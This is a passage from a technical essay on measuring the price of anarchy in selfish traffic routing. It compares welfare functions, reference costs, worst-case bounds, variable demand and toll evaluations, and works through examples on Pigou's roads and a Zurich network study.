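For values of ρ above 1 the formula returns negative numbers, and their ratio gives a "price of anarchy" below 1. The standard remedy in economics is the equally distributed equivalent, the saving that would give the same welfare as the actual savings if everybody had it. It is the average at ρ = 0 and the geometric mean at ρ = 1, and it approaches the smallest saving as ρ grows. It is always in hours or money, so its ratio does not depend on the unit. The table compares the two calculations for identical drivers on Pigou's roads with a reference cost of 2 hours.

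| Inequality aversion ρ | Ratio of the formula's own values | Ratio of equally distributed equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | none (division by zero) | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.16 |

The last column falls towards 1 as ρ grows, because max-min welfare is the same for every split of traffic on these roads.

The max-min ratio of 1.5 also depends on more than the ranking of outcomes. In the classification by Shilov and colleagues (2025), a planner who can compare only levels of welfare may rank outcomes but may not divide one value by another. Squaring every saving keeps all levels in order but turns 1.5 into 2.25. The ratio is meaningful only if savings also share a unit. *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* shows the same limit for approximate solutions, where the properties expected of a good score determine it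 only up to transformations that preserve the order.

### Averages within a class

The Nash ratio of 1.25 treats every member of a class as if they had the class's average saving. In fact, half the members of each class save 1.5 hours on the narrow road, and the other half save 1 hour on the wide one. If the planner multiplies the savings of individual travellers instead, the geometric mean in hours, when a share x uses the narrow road, is

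(2 − x)^x × 1^(1 − x) = (2 − x)^x.

This measure is highest at the Nash optimum found earlier, x = 0.545, where it is 1.227. At equilibrium it is 1, so the ratio is about 1.23. Which class uses which road no longer matters, because each traveller's unit cancels.

The difference between 1.25 and 1.23 is small, but with max-min welfare and savings in hours the two figures are 1.25 and 1. Averaging within a class hides any inequality among its members, so it is accurate only if drivers take turns. If the same people take the wide road every day, the average overstates their savings by 15 minutes, which went to other drivers.

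The ratio also depends on how the analyst defines the classes, because it uses class averages. With a single class, the Nash ratio in hours is the same as the utilitarian one, and with one class per person it is 1.23. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* uses three classes in its Zurich study, for business, commuting and leisure trips, so each average combines short trips across the centre with long ones across the whole city.

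### A smoothness condition for products

The ratio for one network can be computed from its equilibrium and optimum, but a bound for a whole class of games requires a proof. Roughgarden's smoothness argument for sums gives a bound of λ/(1 − μ) for costs and (1 + μ)/λ for payoffs. Tripling one player's payoffs can change the values of λ and μ that the game allows, so the bound, like the ratio, depends on the units.

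Shilov and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with a product. Payoffs are again gains over the baseline, and W is their weighted geometric mean. Take any current outcome and any target outcome. Let D be the geometric mean of the payoffs that players would get if each of them, alone, switched from the current outcome to their part in the target. A game is multiplicatively smooth if there are numbers L, at least 1, and q, above 0 and at most 1, such that for every pair of outcomes

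D ≥ (1/L) × W(target)^q × W(current)^(1 − q).

The exponents q and 1 − q add up to 1 so that the condition still holds when one player's unit changes, because both sides are then multiplied by the same number.

The bound takes three steps. Let the current outcome be an equilibrium and the target the optimum. No player gains by switching alone, so each player's equilibrium payoff is at least what the switch would bring, and therefore W(equilibrium) ≥ D. The smoothness condition then gives

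W(equilibrium) ≥ (1/L) × W(optimum)^q × W(equilibrium)^(1 − q).

Dividing both sides by W(equilibrium)^(1 − q) and taking the q-th root shows that the optimum is at most L^(1/q) times as good as the equilibrium.

This bound can be loose, as in the two-player game from earlier. Both players get 2 at equilibrium and 3 at the optimum, but a player who moves alone towards the optimum gets only 1. With q = 1, the condition therefore requires L = 3, and a smaller q gives a worse bound. The proof guarantees a ratio of at most 3, but the actual ratio is 3/2.

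### The 2^p bound

Shilov and colleagues apply the condition to games in which each player picks exactly one resource from a list. Players can have different weights, and the payoff from a resource falls as the total weight on it rises. For example, when x users share a radio channel equally, each gets 1/x of its capacity. The payoffs are sums of terms of the form α/x^d, with α at least 0 and d at most p. The geometric mean weights each player by their weight in the game.

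The proof bounds payoffs one resource at a time. Let k be the weight on a resource at the current outcome and o the weight on it at the optimum. If a player who uses the resource at the optimum switches to it while the others do not move, the load is at most k + o, because the player's own weight is part of o. This is 1 + k/o times the optimal load, so with powers no higher than p, the player's payoff from the resource is at least the payoff at the optimum divided by (1 + k/o)^p.

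Now average over the players. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so the geometric mean of the factors 1 + k/o is at most

1 + (sum of o × k/o) ÷ (total weight) = 1 + (sum of k) ÷ (total weight) ≤ 2.

The condition therefore holds with L = 2^p and q = 1, and the optimum is at most 2^p times as good as any equilibrium.

For example, suppose two users choose between a channel of capacity 2 and one of capacity 1. If both use the large channel, each gets 1, and neither would gain by moving. If they use different channels, they get 2 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1.41. The ratio of the two geometric means is 1.41, below the bound of 2.

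Because q = 1, the bound also covers players who learn from repeated play without ever settling into an equilibrium. Shilov and colleagues first average each player's payoff over time and then take the geometric mean. If two players take turns receiving payoffs of 1 and 2, each averages 1.5, so the geometric mean of their averages is 1.5, while the geometric mean on any single day is about 1.41. Averaging first therefore treats drivers who take turns as equals.

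### Multiplying costs instead of savings

An older literature also uses the name "Nash social welfare" for a geometric mean of costs, which the planner tries to minimize. *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing* (Bilò, Monaco and colleagues, 2020) studies clients who each choose one server, where the waiting time is a polynomial in the server's load. With finitely many clients, the worst-case ratio is exactly 2^p for polynomials of degree p, whether or not the clients have equal weights. Shilov and colleagues get the same value because their calculation carries over to this case.

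For very many small clients, the worst-case ratio is (e^(1/e))^p, or about 1.44^p, and Pigou's roads reach it when p = 1. The geometric mean of their travel times is x^x, which is lowest when x = 1/e, so that 37 per cent of the traffic takes the narrow road. That road then takes 22 minutes, and the geometric mean is 0.69 of an hour. At equilibrium it is 1 hour, so the ratio is 1/0.69 = 1.44.

The bound has a short proof, similar to the one for 4/3. With travel times fixed at their equilibrium values, nobody could do better by switching routes, so the sum of f × ln t(f) over all roads is at most the sum of g × ln t(f), where f is the equilibrium flow on a road and g is the optimal flow. Subtracting the sum of g × ln t(g) from both sides leaves the sum of g × (ln t(f) − ln t(g)) on the right. For t(x) = x^p, each road's term in that sum equals p × g × ln(f/g), which is at most p × f/e. Summing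 these bounds over all roads shows that the logarithm of the ratio is at most p/e.

Bilò and colleagues point out that these bounds can't be derived by replacing costs with their logarithms and applying the usual theorems for sums, because those theorems bound the ratio of two logarithms, not the ratio of the quantities inside them. For degree 1 and a finite number of equal players, the worst case is 2 for the geometric mean and 5/2 for total cost. With very many small players, the worst case is higher for the geometric mean than for total cost, at 1.44 against 1.33 for degree 1 and 4.36 against 2.15 for degree 4.

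Minimising the geometric mean of costs can favour unequal trips, although Bilò and colleagues say the geometric mean balances equity and efficiency whether a planner maximises or minimises it. Trips of 10 and 50 minutes have a geometric mean of 22 minutes, compared with 30 for two trips of 30 minutes, so a planner who minimises it prefers the unequal pair. A planner who maximises the geometric mean of savings relative to a 2-hour trip prefers the equal pair, which has a mean of 90 minutes against 87.7.

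The two-class example shows the same reversal. The product of the classes' average savings is highest when they share the narrow road equally, but the product of their average travel times is lowest when either class has the narrow road to itself. Multiplying costs also fails the earlier invariance test, because adding an hour-long access road in front of Pigou's roads lowers the ratio for the geometric mean of costs from 1.44 to 1.16.

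This difference affects how to read the results for Zurich. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* defines welfare for the Nash optimum as a product of savings. A search that maximised this product would divide each class's cost by that class's total saving, but the printed formula for the search steps divides it by the class's total cost. As printed, the steps lead towards a low product of costs.

### Routes with several links

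The 2^p bounds apply to games in which every player picks a single resource, such as one of several parallel roads between two places. They don't carry over to routes through a city, which combine several links. Bilò and colleagues prove that when a choice can combine several resources, the ratio for the geometric mean of costs grows almost in proportion to the number of players, even if every travel time is proportional to traffic.

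Their construction can be illustrated with 100 drivers. Ninety are locals, and each can use either their own local street, which takes x minutes with x cars on it, or a private lane, which takes 11 minutes for one car. The other ten are passing through, and each can either drive along all 90 streets in turn or take a private bypass, which takes 900 minutes for one car. Suppose the ten use the streets and the locals use their lanes. Each street then takes 10 minutes, so driving along all 90 takes 900 minutes, and none of the ten would save time by switching to a bypass. A local who switched to the street would increase its travel time to 11 minutes, the same as the lane, so the locals have no reason to switch either.

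If the ten take their bypasses instead, their trips take no longer, and each local can drive an empty street in 1 minute. This cuts total time by only 9 per cent, but it divides the geometric mean of the travel times by 11^0.9, or 8.7. With 180 locals, 20 through drivers and the other times adjusted to match, the factor is 15.5. The price of anarchy for total cost is at most 5/2 on any network of this kind, however many drivers there are.

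The 2^p bound of Shilov and colleagues for payoffs does not apply even to Pigou's two roads, because a driver's saving on the narrow road is 2 − x, which isn't a sum of terms like 1/x. This saving falls to zero as x approaches 2, so no fixed power limits how much of it a driver can lose when traffic grows. Shilov and colleagues leave broader classes of games, and games in which players minimise costs, to future work.

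A crude limit holds on every road network if each traveller's reference cost is at least k times their equilibrium cost, for some k above 1. A traveller with reference cost r and equilibrium cost c saves r − c at equilibrium, and could never save more than r, because no trip has a negative cost. Their best possible saving is therefore at most r/(r − c) times their equilibrium saving, and this ratio is at most k/(k − 1). Because the limit holds for every traveller, it also holds for the average, the geometric mean and the smallest saving.

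With k = 2, the ratio of total savings is at most 2, however steep the travel-time functions and whatever the mix of travellers. In Pigou's network, when the narrow road takes x^100 hours, this ratio is 1.95, while the standard price of anarchy is 18.3. With k = 10, the ratio is at most 1.11 in any network.

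## Which reference cost to use

A ratio of savings depends on the reference cost, though no longer on where an analyst sets the zero of the cost scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* uses the reservation cost, the cost at which a traveller would rather not travel. It lists other candidates, including the status quo, an outside option and a minimum level of service. Another candidate, from traffic statistics, is free-flow time.

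For Nash welfare, Shilov and colleagues (2025) require a reference cost at least as high as each person's cost in any outcome the planner might pick. On the two roads that take x hours and 1/2 + y/2 hours, every trip lasts 40 minutes at equilibrium, and trips last 30 or 45 minutes at the system optimum. With a reference of 42 minutes, everyone saves 2 minutes at equilibrium, but half the drivers lose 3 minutes at the optimum, and a geometric mean doesn't work with negative savings. If drivers do stay at home when a trip would take more than 42 minutes, the planner can't reach that optimum anyway.

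### Reservation cost and demand

With the reservation cost as the reference, a saving is what a person gains by making the trip instead of not making it. The demand curve, which gives the number of trips at each travel time, then also gives the number of people whose reservation cost is at least that high.

The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Traffic Assignment with Elastic Demand* uses this reading. Someone who would accept a 15-minute trip but travels for 10 saves 5 minutes. The sum of these savings is the consumer surplus, the economists' name for what buyers gain beyond what they pay. In the lecture's demand function, 50 − μ/2 people travel when the trip takes μ minutes, so 30 people travel when it takes 40. The keenest would accept 100 minutes and the least keen only 40, so their savings range from 60 minutes to zero and total 900 minutes.

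The lecture also shows why total cost can't be the objective when the number of trips varies. The total is lowest when nobody travels, and a planner could achieve that with a high enough toll. Maximising consumer surplus avoids this because it counts the value of the trips that people give up.

The surplus is hard to measure. IISc asks students how they would do it and points them to a 2016 study of Uber, whose customers see a price and either accept it or don't. Road planners observe a much narrower range of travel times. They can estimate how many people would stop driving if trips took 5 minutes longer, but not how much travel time the keenest drivers would accept, and those drivers can make up most of the total. If one of the 30 travellers above would accept 1,000 minutes instead of about 100, the total saving doubles from 900 to 1,800 minutes, although traffic and travel times stay the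 same.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* doesn't estimate reservation costs for Zurich. It assumes they are large because travellers have no convenient alternative. It leaves lower values, for cities with good alternatives to driving, to future work. This assumption pushes the ratio for total savings towards 1. A reservation cost just above the equilibrium cost makes the ratio very large, but then a fixed number of trips is hard to believe, because a small delay would make many drivers give up their trips.

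### When free entry uses up the savings

If people can join the traffic freely, they may keep joining until the trip is hardly worth making. *Bottleneck Links, Variable Demand, and the Tragedy of the Commons* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2011) describes a single road that costs x^d when a share x of the population uses it, and a trip that is worth 1 to everybody. If both are measured in hours, the trip never costs more than it is worth, so everyone goes, the trip takes an hour, and nobody gains anything. With d = 100, a planner who kept 5 per cent of people at home would cut the trip to about 21 seconds. The people at home would lose nothing, since they gained nothing by travelling, and everyone else would save almost an hour.

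The ratio of total savings is then a positive number divided by zero. In a 2005 version of the paper, Cole and colleagues point out that this happens even if the road takes simply x hours. In that case, the best plan sends half the population, and each person sent travels for 30 minutes and saves 30 minutes.

When people have different reservation costs, they keep some of the surplus at equilibrium. Suppose reservation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 hours, and the road again takes x hours when a fraction x of the population travels. At equilibrium, two thirds of the population travel, the trip takes 40 minutes, and the last person to join has a reservation cost of exactly 40 minutes. A planner maximizing total savings would let only half the population travel, for 30 minutes each, which would make total savings 1.125 times as high as at equilibrium.

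Other welfare functions work less well here. The last person to join always saves nothing, so the max-min ratio still divides by zero. The product of savings is zero if anyone stays at home. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* leaves out people who are indifferent to travelling, but if their number differs between the equilibrium and the optimum, the two averages cover different groups of people.

### Bounds when demand varies

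Chau and Sim (2003), in *The price of anarchy for non-atomic congestion games with symmetric cost maps*, prove an upper bound on the price of anarchy for fixed demand, and a weaker one for variable demand. Their networks allow traffic on one link to delay another, provided the effect is the same in both directions. Cole and colleagues comment that guarantees for benefit minus cost need very strong assumptions. For instance, a bound by Vetta requires the benefits of travel to be so large that everyone travels at the optimum, which excludes cases where too many people travel.

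Cole and colleagues therefore minimise the combined cost, which is the travel cost of those who go plus the reservation cost of those who stay at home, the benefit they lose by not travelling. The pattern with the lowest combined cost also has the highest surplus, because the two always add up to the total of all reservation costs. However, the ratio between equilibrium and optimum differs between the two measures.

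| Reservation costs on a road that takes x hours | Share travelling at equilibrium | Share travelling at the optimum | Ratio of total savings | Ratio of combined costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour for everyone | 1 | 1/2 | none (division by zero) | 1.33 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 hours | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.125 | 1.11 |

The 4/3 in the first row arises as in Pigou's example, with staying at home in place of the wide road. Cole and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that variable demand never raises the worst-case ratio of combined costs above the bound for fixed demand. The bound is therefore still 4/3 for straight-line functions and 2.15 for BPR roads.

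The proof first removes the people who stay at home both at equilibrium and at the optimum. This takes the same amount off both totals, so the ratio can't fall. It then adds a link from the origin to the destination for the people who stay at home in only one of the two cases, with a fixed cost equal to the reservation cost of the last person to travel at equilibrium. Those who stay at home only at equilibrium have reservation costs no higher than this, so the link can't lower the equilibrium total. Those who stay at home only at the optimum have reservation costs no lower, so the link can't raise the optimal total. The new network has fixed demand, so the known bounds apply to it, and because its ratio is at least as high as the original network's, they apply to the original too.

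The bound applies to the ratio of combined costs, which again depends on the choice of zero. If every trip cost and every reservation cost in the second row went up by an hour, nobody would behave differently, but the ratio of combined costs would fall from 1.11 to 1.04. The ratio of savings would stay at 1.125. A planner therefore has to choose between the general bound and a ratio that doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero.

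The result also assumes that each traveller is a negligible share of the traffic. *Bounding the inefficiency of atomic splittable selfish traffic equilibria with elastic demands* (Feng, Gao and Sun, 2014) studies large players who divide their traffic among routes, and concludes that the equilibrium can be worse with variable demand than with fixed demand.

### A train or a promise as the reference

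A planner who can't estimate reservation costs might use the cost of the best alternative, such as a train, which is easier to look up. No one would drive if the train cost them less, so the train's cost is an upper limit on the reservation cost.

Using the cost of an alternative such as a train as the reference cost has an odd effect on the ratio of total savings. Suppose the train costs everyone the equivalent of 3 hours. On Pigou's roads the ratio is then 1.125. If a new line cuts the cost of the train to 1.5 hours, everyone still drives, because the trip by road takes only an hour, but the ratio rises to 1.5. Drivers now gain only half an hour from having the roads, so the 15 minutes that better routing would save them on average is larger relative to that gain. Comparing cities by this ratio would therefore make routing look worse in cities with better trains, even if the roads and traffic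 were the same.

The reference cost could also be a promised maximum travel time, such as 90 minutes. Anyone can check whether trips meet this standard, and using it requires no knowledge of travelers' preferences. But the ratio then depends on the time the planner chooses to promise. On Pigou's roads, the ratio is 1.5 with a promise of 90 minutes and 1.25 with a promise of 2 hours.

### Today's traffic as the reference

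The equilibrium without tolls is the natural reference for judging a reform, because planners can observe it and each person's saving is then their gain from the reform compared with today. But every saving at that equilibrium is zero, so the price of anarchy is undefined on every network. The index of relative welfare improvement also starts from today's traffic, but avoids this problem by dividing by the largest possible gain.

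Under Nash or max-min welfare, measuring savings from current trip times also rules out any reform that lengthens anyone's trip, because that person's saving would be negative. On the roads where trips now take 40 minutes, this excludes the system optimum, under which half the drivers would take 45.

Refunding the toll revenue can remove the obstacle. *Pareto-Improving Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding with Elastic Demand* (Guo and Yang, 2014) studies tolls whose revenue goes back to road users so that each ends up better off than without tolls, in a model where the number of trips varies. On the 40-minute roads with a fixed number of trips, the optimal tolls are worth 30 minutes on the narrow road and 15 on the wide one, and every trip then costs the equivalent of 60 minutes. The average toll is worth 22.5 minutes. If the planner returns that amount to each driver, everyone bears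 37.5 minutes instead of 40. This assumes all drivers value a minute equally.

Reference points have a different role in the theory of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judge options as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. *Stochastic User Equilibrium and Value-of-time Analysis with Reference-dependent Route Choice* (Delle Site and Filippi, 2011) applies this theory to drivers, taking each driver's current route as the reference point.

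With loss aversion, identical drivers facing the same roads can make different choices because they started on different ones. Suppose a free road takes 60 minutes, and a toll road takes 30 minutes and charges a toll worth another 20. Without loss aversion, everyone prefers the toll road, since 50 minutes is less than 60. If losses count double, a driver on the free road stays there, because switching would save 30 minutes but add a toll that feels like 40. A driver on the toll road also stays, because switching would save the toll, worth 20 minutes, but add 30 minutes that feel like 60.

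A psychological reference point therefore changes the equilibrium itself, whereas the reference cost in a price of anarchy only changes how the analyst scores an equilibrium. Delle Site and Filippi also ask whether an equilibrium remains an equilibrium once drivers adopt it as their new status quo, a question that does not arise for a fixed reference cost. They estimate a model with loss aversion from survey data and find, in the example of a tolled town bypass, that building the bypass in phases can exploit loss aversion to raise toll revenue and save travel time.

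### Free-flow time and delay

Free-flow time is a floor under every trip, unlike the other references, which are ceilings. Subtracting it from the travel time gives the delay, and the ratio becomes

(E − F) ÷ (O − F),

where E and O are total travel time at equilibrium and at the system optimum, and F is the total if everyone had empty roads. This ratio shows how much of the delay comes from selfish routing, and not how much of the whole journey does.

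For F, the planner should use the travel time of the quickest empty route for each trip. On Pigou's roads this is the narrow road, which takes no time when empty, so all travel time counts as delay and the ratio is still 4/3. If each driver's delay were instead measured against the empty travel time of the road they actually use, the wide road would never have any delay, because it always takes an hour. A planner who minimised delay would then send everybody there, and the average trip would stay at 60 minutes.

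Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, computed all three totals for the morning peak hour in five urban areas. They estimated who travels where from at least three weeks of mobile phone records per city, and took the roads from OpenStreetMap, a public map. The table gives their average commuting times and the share of delay they reported. The other shares and ratios are calculated from those times.

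| Urban area | Minutes on empty roads | Minutes at equilibrium | Minutes at the optimum | Saving as a share of travel time | Saving as a share of delay | Ratio of total times | Ratio of delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 7.5% | 18% | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 7.7% | 21% | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 4.7% | 16% | 1.05 | 1.19 |
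| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 6.9% | 27% | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 5.7% | 28% | 1.06 | 1.38 |

Dividing the same saving by delay instead of travel time gives a percentage about two and a half to five times as large, and it changes the order of the cities. Porto has the least congestion of the five and the highest ratio of delays, but a driver there would save 1.1 minutes on average, against 2.6 in Rio. A planner with money for one routing scheme should look at the minutes saved per driver and the number of drivers. Çolak and colleagues thought most drivers wouldn't notice the savings, which are smaller than the usual variation in travel time from weather, events and traffic lights.

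The worst-case bound is also higher when free-flow time is left out of the cost. On BPR roads, selfish routing wastes at most 53.5 per cent of the equilibrium delay, so the ratio of delays can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.535), or 2.15. The BPR road next to a 15-minute road reaches this limit. At the demand where the standard ratio peaks at 1.22, trips take 15 minutes at equilibrium and an average of 12.33 at the optimum. The quickest route takes 10 minutes when empty, so the delays are 5 and 2.33 minutes, a ratio of 2.15.

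Planners can observe free-flow time, but they have to choose a definition. The *2018 Traffic Scorecard Report* from INRIX, a traffic-data company, defines free flow as the best performance over 24 hours. Planners could also calculate free-flow time from speed limits. The choice matters because an error in F is small relative to the whole trip but large relative to the delay. If Porto's free-flow time were one minute longer than in the table, the ratio of delays would rise from 1.38 to 1.58, while the ratio of total times would stay at 1.06.

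Nash welfare needs a reference cost that is bad for everybody, so free-flow time doesn't work. Minimising the product of delays relative to free-flow time would favour unequal trips, as minimising the product of costs does. It makes sense to add delays up or to find the longest one.

### The access road again

Adding an access road that takes every driver an hour and never clogs before Pigou's roads affects the candidate reference costs differently. As with the half-hour access road earlier, the analyst may have only just started counting that hour, or the trip may really have become longer, for example because a bridge has closed.

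| Reference cost | Two roads only | Access road newly counted | Trip really an hour longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ratio) | 1.333 | 1.143 | 1.143 |
| Reservation cost of 3 hours for the original trip | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Equilibrium without tolls | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Free-flow time | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

If we start counting an hour that drivers already spent on the trip, their reservation cost rises by an hour too, so their gain from travelling doesn't change. If the bridge closes and the trip becomes an hour longer, their reservation cost stays the same and their gain falls by an hour. The 15 minutes that rerouting saves are then a quarter of that gain instead of an eighth. The ratio of delays is the same in both cases, because the travel time on empty roads also rises by an hour.

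When the bridge closes, the standard ratio falls because 15 minutes is a smaller part of a longer trip, but the ratio of savings for the same drivers rises because those 15 minutes are a larger part of a smaller benefit.

The reference cost and the travel costs must be measured from the same point of the trip. When they come from different sources, a mismatch can go unnoticed and make the ratio wrong. Suppose a survey finds that commuters would accept 3 hours from door to door, and the access road takes one of those hours. An analyst who uses 3 hours in a model of only the two parallel roads gets a ratio of 1.125. The correct reference for that model is 2 hours, which gives 1.25.

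*Invariant Price of Anarchy* argues that the ratio for the parallel roads should not depend on whether a traveller starts at the junction or before the access road. Its reference cost doesn't guarantee this. If two commuters would each accept a trip of up to 3 hours and one lives an hour further out, the distant commuter saves less relative to that limit on the same roads. The ratio is the same for both only if the distant commuter would accept a trip of up to 4 hours.

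### Fairness and the fallback

Nash took the reference point to be what the parties get if they fail to agree. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen objected to treating the resulting agreement as fair. Where unemployment is high, workers may accept terrible pay because they would starve without a contract. An agreement that shares the gains evenly from that starting point can still exploit them, because their bargaining power is weak.

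The same thing can happen on Pigou's roads. Suppose half the drivers could take a train they consider equivalent to a 75-minute drive, while the other half have no train and a reservation cost of 3 hours. At equilibrium everyone drives for an hour, so the first group saves 15 minutes and the second saves 2 hours. A planner who maximises the product of the two groups' average savings gives the narrow road to the drivers with the train. Their saving triples to 45 minutes, while the other drivers still take an hour.

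Max-min welfare picks the same pattern, although people usually recommend it to protect the worst-off, because the people with the best alternative to driving save the least from it. Smaller differences between the groups' alternatives also skew the result. If their reservation costs are 15 minutes apart, Nash welfare gives the group with the better alternative three quarters of the 30-minute trips, and if they are 30 minutes or more apart, it gives that group all of them.

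One reply is that Nash's theory describes what rational bargainers would agree to, not what they deserve. A city that needs consent for a toll has to consider what people would get without an agreement, because those who can easily leave are harder to keep in it. This is a reason to use the reference cost for prediction, but it doesn't answer Sen's point about fairness.

Another reply is to choose a different reference. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who gave axioms for the Nash welfare function in 1979, measured gains from a state that would be among the worst imaginable for everyone, so nobody's bargaining position affects the result. In the road example, if the reference is 3 hours for both groups, they share the narrow road equally. But this assumes that 3 hours is equally bad for both groups, and Nash welfare was attractive because it seemed to need no such comparison.

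The objection is weakest when welfare is a plain sum of savings, because the reference then adds the same amount to the welfare of every traffic pattern and can't affect who gets the fast road. The two groups' reservation costs average 2.125 hours, and the ratio of total savings is 1.22 whichever group takes the narrow road. The reservation costs still affect the size of the ratio. If the first group had no train either and would also accept 3 hours, the ratio would be 1.125.

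## How the measure changes the verdict on a toll

A toll changes which road each traveller takes and what each one pays, and both changes affect a ratio of savings. On Pigou's roads, suppose half the travellers value an hour at 1 and half at 3, and everyone's reference cost is two hours of their own time. Without a toll, everyone spends an hour on the narrow road, so a low-value traveller saves 1 and a high-value traveller saves 3. Now suppose the planner charges 0.5 for the narrow road.

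The toll is worth 30 minutes to a low-value traveller and 10 minutes to a high-value one. Low-value travellers therefore leave the narrow road until it is 30 minutes quicker than the wide one, which happens when only the high-value half is left. Each high-value traveller then spends time worth 1.5 and pays a toll of 0.5, so their saving rises from 3 to 4. The low-value travellers spend an hour on the wide road, and their saving stays at 1.

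In the table, the toll counts as money lost, and the benchmark is the best pattern on the roads without a toll.

| Welfare function | Welfare with no toll | Welfare with a toll of 0.5 | Best welfare without a toll | Ratio with no toll | Ratio with the toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 1.10 |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 1.73 | 2 | 2.17 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
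| Max-min (smallest) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The toll produces exactly the traffic a utilitarian planner wants. The remaining gap between 2.5 and 2.75 is the average toll payment, since half the travellers pay 0.5 each. A Nash planner would prefer both classes to share the narrow road but still approves of the toll, because it raises one class's saving by a third and leaves the other's unchanged. A max-min planner considers only the low-value class, which gains nothing.

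### Two travellers and a toll of 4

*Invariant Price of Anarchy*, a paper for the 2026 World Congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, tests tolls on two networks. The smaller one has two travellers and three links. Travel time is fixed on two of the links and rises with traffic on the third. One traveller cares mostly about time, the other more about distance and money. The paper compares no toll with a toll of 4 on the third link.

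With the toll, the utilitarian ratio rose from 1.055 to 1.086, the Nash ratio fell from 1.134 to 1.057, and the max-min ratio stayed at 1.143. The paper concludes that a planner who adds up savings should prefer no toll, that a planner who multiplies them should prefer the toll, and that the two options are equal under the max-min measure.

The disagreement comes partly from the planner's attitude to inequality. The paper attributes it to what the planner can compare between travellers, and describes max-min as the case where utilities aren't comparable at all. But the paper's own classification assigns that case to Nash welfare. Max-min applies when the planner has a common unit and cares only about the smallest saving.

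### The Zurich study

The larger network is a simplified road map of Zurich with 188 nodes and 525 links, taken from OpenStreetMap. The 14,178 trips come from a one-day transport simulation that the researchers calibrated with population data from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office. Business travellers care most about time and least about money, leisure travellers the reverse, and commuters fall in between. Travel times follow the BPR function with its default values of 0.15 and 4, and the number of trips is fixed.

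For each toll rate, the researchers found the equilibrium by minimising the sum of areas for several classes, and searched for the optimum with the Frank–Wolfe method. Each round of the search calculates how welfare would change if one more traveller from each group used each link, then shifts traffic towards the links where the change is most favourable, rather than towards the quickest routes. Each welfare function needs its own search because an extra traveller affects each one differently.

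As the toll rises from zero, the ratio tends to rise and then fall. It peaks at a toll of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ Swiss francs per kilometre for utilitarian welfare and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for max-min. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* shows the Nash curve only in a chart. Raising the toll from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ francs per kilometre lowers the utilitarian ratio substantially, but has no such effect on the max-min or Nash ratio. By the max-min measure, no toll in the range is more efficient than charging nothing.

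These rates are strangely small. At 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ francs per kilometre, the toll for a ten-kilometre trip is about a sixth of a centime. Someone who values an hour at 20 francs would pay that to save 0.3 seconds, so such a toll should hardly affect traffic. The true unit may be francs per metre, which would make the toll 16 centimes per kilometre, a plausible charge. The order of the peaks would be the same in either unit, but a planner couldn't use the rates as printed.

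### Whether the optimum pays the toll

The Zurich formulas subtract tolls from travellers' savings both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the optimum used as the benchmark changes with the toll rate. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* uses a fixed benchmark instead. Its "engineered" price of anarchy includes the toll in drivers' costs at equilibrium but calculates the optimal cost for the original roads, without the toll.

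On Pigou's roads, the utilitarian ratio for the two classes depends heavily on how we count the toll. The table gives the ratio under three ways of counting it.

| Toll on the narrow road | Average minutes per trip | Toll as a transfer | Toll lost, optimum without a toll | Toll lost, optimum pays it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 45 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
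| 1.5 | 45 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1.03 | 1.375 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1 |

A toll of 3 empties the narrow road. Everyone then spends an hour on the wide road, and nobody is better off than with no toll. Yet this toll has a ratio of 1 in the last column, the best possible, because a planner who had to pay 3 for each traveller on the narrow road would also leave it empty. As the toll rises from 1.5 to 3, that ratio falls from 1.09 to 1 while the average trip lengthens from 45 minutes to 60.

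The moving benchmark also makes the toll of 0.5 look better than it is under max-min welfare. The low-value class saves 1 at equilibrium with or without the toll. But if the toll also applies to the optimum, the most that class can save falls from 1.5 to 1.125, and so does the max-min ratio, even though the toll does not help the class.

This complicates the verdicts on the two-traveller network, if its figures follow the same formulas. Including a toll in travellers' costs cannot raise welfare at the optimum. When the utilitarian ratio rises from 1.055 to 1.086, the total saving at equilibrium must therefore have fallen by at least 3 per cent. The Nash ratio, however, can fall either because Nash welfare rises at equilibrium or because it falls at the optimum. Nash welfare at equilibrium rose only if the toll reduced Nash welfare at the optimum by less than about 7 per cent, which cannot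 be determined from the ratios alone. An unchanged max-min ratio means only that the smallest saving changed in the same proportion at equilibrium and at the optimum, so it could have halved in both.

A ratio can also rise when a toll changes no one's route. Suppose both of Pigou's roads charge 0.5 and the money is lost. Everyone still takes the narrow road, but the average saving falls from 2 to 1.5 at equilibrium and from 2.75 to 2.25 at the optimum, so the utilitarian ratio rises from 1.375 to 1.5. A charge per kilometre on every road has partly the same effect, because drivers must pay for at least the shortest possible distance whichever route they take. That may explain some of the initial rise in the Zurich curves, although a large reservation cost would keep the effect small.

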